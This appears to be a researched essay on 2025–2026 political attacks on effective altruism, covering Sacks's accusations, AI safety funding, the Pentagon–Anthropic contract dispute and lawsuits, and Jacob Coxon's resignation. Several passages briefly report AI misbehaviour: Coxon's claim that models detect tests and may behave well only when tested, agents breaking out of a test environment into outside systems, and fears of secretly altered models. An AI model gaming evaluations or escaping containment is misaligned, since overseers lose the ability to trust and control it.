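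Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared the bill to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft, and argued that simple rules now could prevent a restrictive reaction like the one against nuclear power, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

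Amodei (2025) gave a longer answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote of "inaccurate claims" about the company without naming Sacks. He listed its government contracts, its praise for President Trump's AI plan and its hiring from both parties. He pointed out that the Senate had rejected the ban on state laws 99 to 1, and that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Neither his statement nor Sacks's post, as reported, mentioned effective altruism or its donors.

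The best argument against Sacks is that SB 53 exempts start-ups, since a company trying to crush them would be unlikely to ask for such a law. The Senate vote also suggests that opposition to the ban went far beyond one lab. But Anthropic could still gain from SB 53. It already had its responsible scaling policy, so a duty to publish such plans was probably easier for it to meet than for other large developers. It was also the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Both facts are compatible with self-interest, though the likely losers would have been OpenAI, Google and Meta, not the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect.

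Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" when they warn about AI, and called the dispute a real philosophical divide. The safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried, but thought this made the company hypocritical, because its example helped make it acceptable for anyone to build AI. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Anthropic was spending billions on the technology it feared, and that Sacks and other members of the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests themselves. The evidence that Anthropic is sincere weakens the accusation of "fear-mongering" more than the rest of the charge, since a company can honestly believe in a rule and still profit from it.

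### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks extended the accusation from one company to a whole field, writing on X that Americans distrusted AI because of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. He was still using the phrase in September 2026. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced his argument to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. Weiss-Blatt argued that much of their money came from a few donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. She put the donors' combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion.

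Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, had already made a vaguer version of the charge. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) put the committee's funding at $100 million and named Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as backers. The committee warned of a "vast force" trying to slow down AI but did not name effective altruism or any donor, whereas Sacks later named both.

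Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, as evidence that what he called "propaganda money" had changed American opinion. The comparison doesn't show this, because the two countries also differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could produce a gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised another objection, telling Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors' money had caused American distrust, Americans would presumably be repeating the donors' arguments.

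Open Philanthropy replied that technology had greatly improved human welfare, that AI could do the same, and that leaders of both parties recognised AI's risks. It described the work it funds as "thoughtful" and "nonpartisan". It did not dispute Weiss-Blatt's total in the reply Roytburg quoted.

### How much the donors spent

The total is plausible. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, later reported $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Adding the estimated $100 million or more for each of 2021 and 2022 gives more than $700 million, not counting 2023, the years before 2021 or other donors' giving in 2024 and 2025.

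The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the EA movement's main forum, compares the main funders. It warns that many of its numbers are guesses and that some money appears twice. These five expected to give the most in 2026:

| Funder | Source of the money | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
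| Longview Philanthropy | Several large donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |

The entries for 2025 total a little over half a billion dollars, roughly three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. Critics are right that the field depends heavily on one couple's fortune. By 2026, however, the third-largest funder on the list was the non-profit that controls OpenAI, although the estimate for its funding also covers work on cybersecurity and biosecurity.

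Critics sometimes quote larger figures. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that six EA-aligned grantmakers spent $1.25 billion in 2025. That total probably includes spending on causes other than AI safety, because Coefficient Giving alone gave about $1 billion that year across all its programmes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

Sacks's argument depends more on what the money paid for than on the total. Coefficient Giving's figures cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people, and it does not publish a separate figure for policy. The bulletin's estimate for 2025 is about $50 million higher, but it counts grants by a different method, so the difference is not an estimate of policy spending. The largest recent grants were for research, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, more than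 $70 million for the laboratory Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Donors also funded policy work. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a grant of $11.5 million over two years to the think tank of that name. But Open Philanthropy's policy staff described most of their AI grants as going to training and basic research. So "propaganda money" poorly describes the total, though it might fit some unknown fraction.

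### Funding, belief and direction

The phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" conflates three claims about safety groups: that the same donors fund them, that they share beliefs, such as that AI could kill everyone, and that they follow someone's instructions. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt had good evidence for the first two. This does not prove the third, because donors naturally look for people who already agree with them. Roytburg noted that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map shared language but did not necessarily coordinate. Weiss-Blatt nevertheless called the field "top down".

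A donor can influence a field without giving orders. If it funds one kind of group and turns away another, the first kind will grow, and ambitious people will notice. Coefficient Giving says openly that when it thinks an organisation should exist and doesn't, it sees helping to create one as part of its job. That is good evidence for a modest version of Weiss-Blatt's claim, that some of these groups exist because of a donor's plan, even if nobody controls what they say afterwards.

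Effective altruists argued about the same problem shortly after the 2024 US election, when lukeprog, an Open Philanthropy official, defended its grants in *lukeprog's quick takes*. The official wrote that grantees often disagreed with one another and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies, that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work, and that its AI staff spent almost no time promoting particular policies themselves. When questioned, lukeprog acknowledged that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but added that other donors could pay for such work and that good proposals were scarcer than money.

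One critic in the discussion thought this understated the effect. The critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and argued that its preferences therefore discouraged people from working with the political right. The official disputed the figure, particularly for AI policy. The critic also guessed that publicly criticising Moskovitz could hurt a group's chances of a grant. If true, that would bring the donors closer to exercising control, but the critic gave no example.

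Proof that a donor directed these groups might be a grant agreement that required a group to support a bill, a message in which the donor's staff dictated or approved a public statement, a grant cancelled because the recipient had changed its mind, or testimony from someone who had worked at one of the groups and taken the orders. A general-support grant like the one to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is weak evidence of control because the recipient decides how to spend the money, although hoping for renewal may still make it cautious.

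Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a committee on the other side of the argument, and in June 2026 OpenAI stated that it did not direct the committee. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that the head of an affiliated group had listed OpenAI among its funders and said that "the corporate funders all have a say". The committee denied that OpenAI had ever funded it and said that its two leaders made every decision. The affiliated group head's remark doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a say, but it is the right kind of evidence because it came from an insider describing who made the decisions. Neither Sacks nor OpenAI has produced a comparable statement about EA donors and the groups they fund.

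The closest thing to the propaganda campaign that Sacks described came later, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April 2026 that AI safety groups were signing up online content creators to spread warnings about the technology. Organising messages for the public is a normal part of political campaigning, and Leading the Future's network did it too. The effort would support Sacks's claim only if the donors had planned it or chosen the messages.

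OpenAI's subpoenas might have turned up evidence that outsiders were directing Encode, since the company had demanded Encode's complete funding record and any sign of coordination with Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute. Encode declined to provide this material, as advocacy groups often do to protect their supporters' privacy. Kwon wrote that most of OpenAI's questions "still haven't been answered" and that the period for gathering evidence had closed.

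## The Pentagon dispute and the White House campaign against effective altruism in 2026

In 2025 David Sacks accused effective altruist donors of spreading propaganda, but no official penalty followed. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attacked Anthropic for its "rhetoric" of effective altruism (EA) in the same post that cut it off from military contractors. In September his department and allies of President Trump attacked the EA movement. Some of the government's disagreements with Anthropic, including one over the terms of a contract, did not depend on EA.

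### The contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The fullest account of how the relationship failed is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

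In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Dario Amodei argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

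On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Amodei also made his case publicly, in a long essay that month and a newspaper interview in February.

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that, Fortune (2026) reported, the government had kept for firms from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that the company was essential to national security. On 26 February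 Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

### The posts and the penalties

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He called the company "woke" and its staff "Leftwing nut jobs", but did not mention effective altruism. In a post a little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic and Amodei of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to "strong-arm" the military, and mocked the company's terms of service as "defective altruism". He wrote that Anthropic's real aim was a veto over military operations. He told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

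Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the same day, attributed the impasse to its two exceptions. The department formally notified the company on 4 March, and soon afterwards told its own units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Other agencies, including the Treasury, had already begun cutting off access. Anthropic said that more than 100 corporate customers had contacted it in alarm and that it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

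The department's conduct was inconsistent. On the morning Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, government officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity.

### The court rulings

The department had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The results differed:

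| | Procurement law on national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Early ruling | Penalties suspended, 26 March | Request to suspend the exclusion denied, 8 April |
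| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |
| Finding on free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No causal link to protected speech |

Most of the difference comes from the definitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The majority held that the government need not show a bad motive under the 2018 law. The judges saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, it doesn't legally matter whether the people who set limits on Claude are effective altruists.

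The courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She cited as evidence Hegseth's phrase about effective altruism and other remarks on the company's arrogance and ideology. She also noted that the posts came a day after Amodei's public refusal and before the department had made the formal findings that the law requires. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The courts were also judging different acts. Lin reviewed the two posts as well as a formal designation, and a hostile post is much better evidence of the motive for the post itself than of the motive for a later decision that officials wrote up in legal terms.

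Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the appeals court. She read the 2018 law as covering intentionally deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

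### Whether effective altruism caused the dispute

Anthropic's ties to effective altruism were public long before the dispute, but the department still vetted the company, cleared it for secret work and gave it a large agreement. The changes in the following months were the department's demand for a new clause and then the publicity. Since the ties had not bothered the department in July 2025, they cannot by themselves explain the break in February 2026.

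Lin's account of the emails between Michael and Amodei includes no complaint about the movement, and neither do the reasons she quotes from the four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March to justify the designation. Michael objected to Anthropic's insistence on its terms, to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and to an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department before the penalties that Anthropic did not object to that use.

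Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. This argument was weak because, on the undisputed evidence, Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. The government also eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The security argument was more serious for new versions, which the department needs and Anthropic trains. Government lawyers argued that the company could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". If officials really feared this, the beliefs of the people who train Claude would matter, and effective altruism might be a genuine reason for distrust.

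That possibility is the best case for treating EA as a cause, but it lacks evidence. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government would also have needed some reason to think effective altruists more likely to tamper with a model than other people with strong moral views, and Hegseth gave none in his post.

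Supporters of the Pentagon could defend it without mentioning effective altruism. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, Joel Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that the military faces too much uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This worry is reasonable, and it would apply equally to a supplier with no EA ties.

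The contract explains why the two sides parted, but not why the department punished Anthropic so severely. As Lin pointed out, the department could have bought from someone else. Instead, it tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought an order so broad could only be "a power play aimed at destroying the company".

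Party politics probably helps to explain the severity. Trump's insults were about the left. Curi and Caputo report that the White House and its allies thought Anthropic employed too many "Biden-era liberals", and that officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because "Dario's a little too weird". In a leaked internal message, Amodei told staff that the department disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. He had reason to describe the company as a victim of politics, but Lin's summary of his message does not list effective altruism among the causes. Democrats also took Anthropic's side. *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), from Senator Chris Coons' office, called the company's two limits "commonsense policies".

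A better test would be a company with no EA ties that refused the same clause, but there is no such case to compare, since by Hegseth's account no other supplier had raised Anthropic's concerns. The existing evidence suggests that Hegseth used "effective altruism" mainly as a name for what annoyed him, which was a company giving moral reasons for telling the military what it could not do. He may also have disliked the movement itself, and that may have made him harsher. But people worried about civil liberties or faulty weapons could support Anthropic's two limits without accepting EA ideas.

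### The September posts

In September the argument shifted to AI regulation in general. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race to build superintelligence. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk called for slower development after several episodes in which AI agents hacked outside companies. Trump rejected the warnings. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 14 September.

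That week a Department of War account on X posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and said the country would continue to be "AI DOMINANT". Scribner reported that the same account shared a Fox News interview in which Michael said that EA and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Michael had negotiated with Amodei over the winter, and the appeals court had not yet ruled on the exclusion that his memo had helped justify. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

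Forlini quoted Hegseth's remark about "sanctimonious rhetoric" alongside these posts, which makes the campaign look more continuous than it was. Hegseth had made the remark seven months earlier, about a contract. The September posts came in response to calls for a slowdown, and the administration's stated objection was that the safety movement's approach would let China win the AI race.

Forlini argued that Trump and other opponents of regulation were attacking EA to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The timing supports this, since Altman and Musk were among those urging caution at the time. Neither was plausibly an effective altruist, and Altman's allies had blamed the movement for nearly ending his career. It was easier to attack a little-known movement with odd-sounding causes than to explain why the heads of rival labs shared its worry. The White House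 had also supported a ban on state AI laws in 2025, so its opposition to regulation was older than this campaign.

Even so, EA was closer to what was actually at issue in September than it had been in February. Its donors had paid for much of the research and advocacy behind the warnings. Officials may sincerely have believed, as Sacks did, that this money had manufactured the alarm, though that belief could also be politically useful.

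The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI had grown since the posts began. One poll cannot show that the posts caused any increase, particularly in a month full of alarming news about AI.

### The memo about Amodei

In the week after the posts, a memo attacking the movement began to circulate inside the White House. eNCA's version of the AFP report calls it "a White House memo", but Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, write that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House, and that it was "drafted with Trump in mind". The memo is therefore good evidence of what some of Trump's allies wanted him to think, but it does not by itself show that he or his staff adopted its arguments.

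The memo says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". It accuses the movement of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", future people over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans. It also mentions abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried. Curi and Caputo note that it does not directly connect Amodei with these ideas. Instead, it accuses him and his sister Daniela of being among the people who "built the network".

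This overstates Amodei's part. He was an early supporter, whatever he has said since about membership, but he did not found the movement's organisations or run its largest funder. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, would have been a much better example of a builder than either sibling.

The choice of Amodei makes more sense as politics. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw him as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on AI safety. The midterm elections were weeks away, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. Hostility to Anthropic had become hard to separate from hostility to effective altruism, and an attack on either could damage both.

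### Critics outside the administration

Dislike of effective altruism extended beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous", and that their claims about AI safety are "bullshit". The donor had invested in an AI company, which gave them a financial reason to dislike calls for restraint. Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were meanwhile promoting a more positive message about AI, which also suited their companies' commercial interests. Musk was less consistent. He had called for a slowdown himself, but *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes him describing the public reaction to Coxon's warning as a long-prepared "psy op".

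Writers in left-wing magazines also attacked the movement, but as a philosophy for billionaires. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, called it a "techbro creed" whose excesses were far worse than the doom-mongering that Trump complained about. The memo, by contrast, had described a left-wing sect that cared too little about Americans. Both descriptions have some basis, because most members lean left and much of the money has come from a few very rich donors.

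### The movement's reply

The heads of two EA organisations responded in interviews with AFP in November. Zachary Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that it could better explain how it approaches hard questions and trade-offs.

Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thought it was good that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". He thought people were noticing the movement because it had become large enough to influence the world.

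The philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas helped inspire the movement, was more combative. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, answered the line about shrimp and families with figures from GiveWell, which says it has directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. He also cited a finding in The Economist that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it, though this is weak evidence of what voters who first heard of it from the Pentagon think.

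Singer's figures are a good answer to the charge that effective altruists neglect human beings, but a poor answer to the charge that they put "foreigners over citizens". GiveWell's charities work mainly in poor countries because a donation saves more lives there, and effective altruists generally hold that a stranger's life abroad matters as much as a neighbour's. The memo caricatured that principle. Explaining it better might correct the caricature without winning over people who think Americans should come first.

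## The resignation of Jacob Coxon and the charge that safety staff are planted

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X about a week before the Department of War began posting against effective altruism (EA). He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Within days, critics were linking him to EA and arguing that he had joined the labs with the movement's aims already in mind. OpenAI's lawyer had privately raised a similar doubt in 2024 by asking Leopold Aschenbrenner whether he was loyal to the company. Coxon's critics raised theirs publicly, and some of the evidence for it could be checked.

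### The resignation

Coxon published the posts on Tuesday, 8 September 2026. He said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026). The most detailed hostile account was *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and has long tried to build it. Goertzel did not question Coxon's ability. Coxon had won a silver medal for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked as a biostatistician before he joined OpenAI.

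Coxon worked on pretraining at Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of text and other data and gains much of its ability. People usually accuse safety staff of being planted, but Coxon's job was to help make the models more capable.

The posts were mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would automatically improve its own abilities. Coxon expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and gain real power and resources. He said the two companies were intent on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Gonzales (2026) writes in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* that Coxon warned the systems could become extraordinarily dangerous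 if developers fail to solve fundamental safety problems.

Coxon explained his decision more fully the next day, in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he had reached his breaking point because models were getting harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. He also said that models now know when engineers are testing them and will think about it. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, so a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

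He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pressing on. Axios called him a whistleblower, a term normally used for someone who reveals hidden wrongdoing, but Coxon had mostly made an argument about incentives that anyone could assess.

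Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios spoke to him. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had already said much the same thing. Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

The closest thing to a response from inside Anthropic came from Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon, who had just denounced the company, was correct and that there was no plan yet.

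### Four months at Anthropic

Reports of how long Coxon worked at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. Four months is the better figure because Coxon gave it to Axios himself. He also told Axios that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and that he left two months before his would have, which is consistent with four months there.

He had a small motive to exaggerate, since giving up shares looks more impressive when one is about to receive them. But Anthropic could easily have corrected him, and it does not seem to have done so publicly. By his account, he joined Anthropic in about May 2026. If his three years in research cover both companies, he had spent a little over two and a half of them at OpenAI.

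His finances are also relevant to his motives. He lost his Anthropic shares by leaving early, a few weeks before the company filed to go public, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI. A campaign that hurt only Anthropic might have raised their value, but he had criticised OpenAI in the same posts.

### Goertzel's case

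Goertzel published his article on 15 September and credited his son with the initial research. In his summary of Coxon's story, a "long-time AGI doomer invades Big Tech" and then picks the moment to go public, with help from an EA network skilled at handling the press. He gave three main grounds for this account.

- In 2021 Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London institution that describes itself as a "college of political technology" and that has reportedly received grants from two EA funds.
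- In 2022 he reportedly received a scholarship of $20,159 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, under a programme for people interested in the long-term future.
- For years 80,000 Hours, the EA careers charity, had advised talented young people to take jobs at the leading labs and change them from within.

Goertzel also thought Coxon had interpreted everything at the labs through two ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made influential. One is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could pursue almost any aim, including a terrible one. The other is that a system pursuing nearly any aim hard enough will try to gather resources and remove obstacles, because both help with most aims. Someone who accepts both ideas will find a fast-improving AI frightening before seeing any particular evidence about it.

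The article is milder than its title. Goertzel thought Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that changing labs from within "isn't a stupid idea". He mainly objected that the public had heard a false story about an ordinary programmer who looked at his work one day and got scared. He also wrote that he would probably hire Coxon for pretraining work "if he wasn't a doomer", an unusually open admission that an AI developer might reject a qualified person because of beliefs about risk.

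### Other versions of the charge

Conservative outlets also took up the story. Two days after the resignation, Bolt (2026) wrote on the news site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". The scholarship figure came from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profit funding and had found the figure in the foundation's filings.

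On 24 September, Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. According to the outlet's summary, reposted on the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation, but "familiar sources" contradicted him. One source claimed that DEY. had arranged interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known safety advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

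The broadest version of the charge appeared on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper with a conservative reputation. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, claimed to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. According to Wang, they exploited Coxon's resignation, an escape by OpenAI's experimental agents in July, and an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

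Wang's case relies mostly on dates and connections. On 21 July OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 agents had broken out of a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced bills in the House. Anthropic was among the largest sources of donations to both men's campaigns. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American labs signed the letter, which asked the government to slow the frontier of automated AI development.

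Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, had given the letter organisational support. Wang linked Guidelight's leaders to EA through their careers and donations. Page Hedley had spoken at an EA conference in 2016 and been a director of Longview Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work and once received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Steven Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and donated to a political committee that got most of its money from a group financed mainly by Anthropic. For Encode, Wang used the list of supporters that the group publishes. OpenAI had tried to discover Encode's funders by subpoena a year earlier.

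Hedley has a clear tie to the movement because he worked for an EA funder. Adler's is much weaker. Roots of Progress promotes technological progress, so it is an unlikely place to train people for an anti-technology campaign, and donating to a committee does not make someone an ally of its other donors. Adler has since said that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

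The evidence shows that people with EA ties helped to organise a letter and had funders in common, but it does not show premeditation. OpenAI's own agents caused the July incident, and no campaigner could have scheduled it. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an earlier one, so its text cannot all have been written in response to that week's news. Campaigners may well have used the incident once it happened, and may have had plans ready for something like it, but lobbyists in every field do the same. The ties Wang traced belong to Guidelight and Encode, not to Coxon.

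### What the record supports

The claims about Coxon himself vary a great deal in how well anyone has established them.

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow at Newspeak House in 2021 | Goertzel | Plausible and easy to check |
| Newspeak House took EA money | Goertzel, who writes "reportedly" | Second-hand |
| $20,159 from Good Ventures in 2022 | Capital Research Center, as relayed by Goertzel | Programme existed; award to Coxon unconfirmed |
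| 80,000 Hours advised people to join labs | The charity's public advice | Documented |
| Coxon joined the labs because of that advice | Nothing beyond the order of events | Inferred |
| DEY. booked his interviews | Unnamed sources of Pirate Wires | Reported, unconfirmed |
| He timed his exit for maximum effect | The date of the exit | Inferred |

Even if every detail is right, the fellowship is a weak tie to effective altruism, because it connects Coxon only to a place that may have received grants from the movement. Newspeak House described its 2024 programme as helping mid-career technologists to understand British civic life, so that they can start projects or "seek strategic positions in key institutions". Ambitious people take fellowships to get influential jobs, and the programme was about civic life in Britain, so the last phrase is little reason for suspicion.

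The scholarship would be a real tie, because it would mean that the movement's largest donors had once paid him. Goertzel called the exact figure "online gossip", since the records that name recipients no longer seem to be public. A copy of the foundation's filing would show whether Coxon received the money, but not what he thought in 2022. People who take such a scholarship presumably care about the long-term future, but Coxon then spent about three years making models more powerful, which is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that the work was intolerable.

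Goertzel's conclusion that Coxon "was an EA before he was a hands-on AI researcher" goes beyond the evidence. He cites no statement in which Coxon used the label. He also treats the research institute MIRI as EA's "harder-line wing", although MIRI is older than the movement.

Coxon's known reply is the general denial that Pirate Wires reported. He does not seem to have publicly answered the points about the fellowship or the money, and Anthropic does not seem to have addressed them either. Fortune examined the company's safety culture in November, after Coxon had joined a protest outside its headquarters. A spokesperson responded with a general defense of Anthropic's effort to create "a race to the top on safety".

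### Whether earlier beliefs discredit the warning

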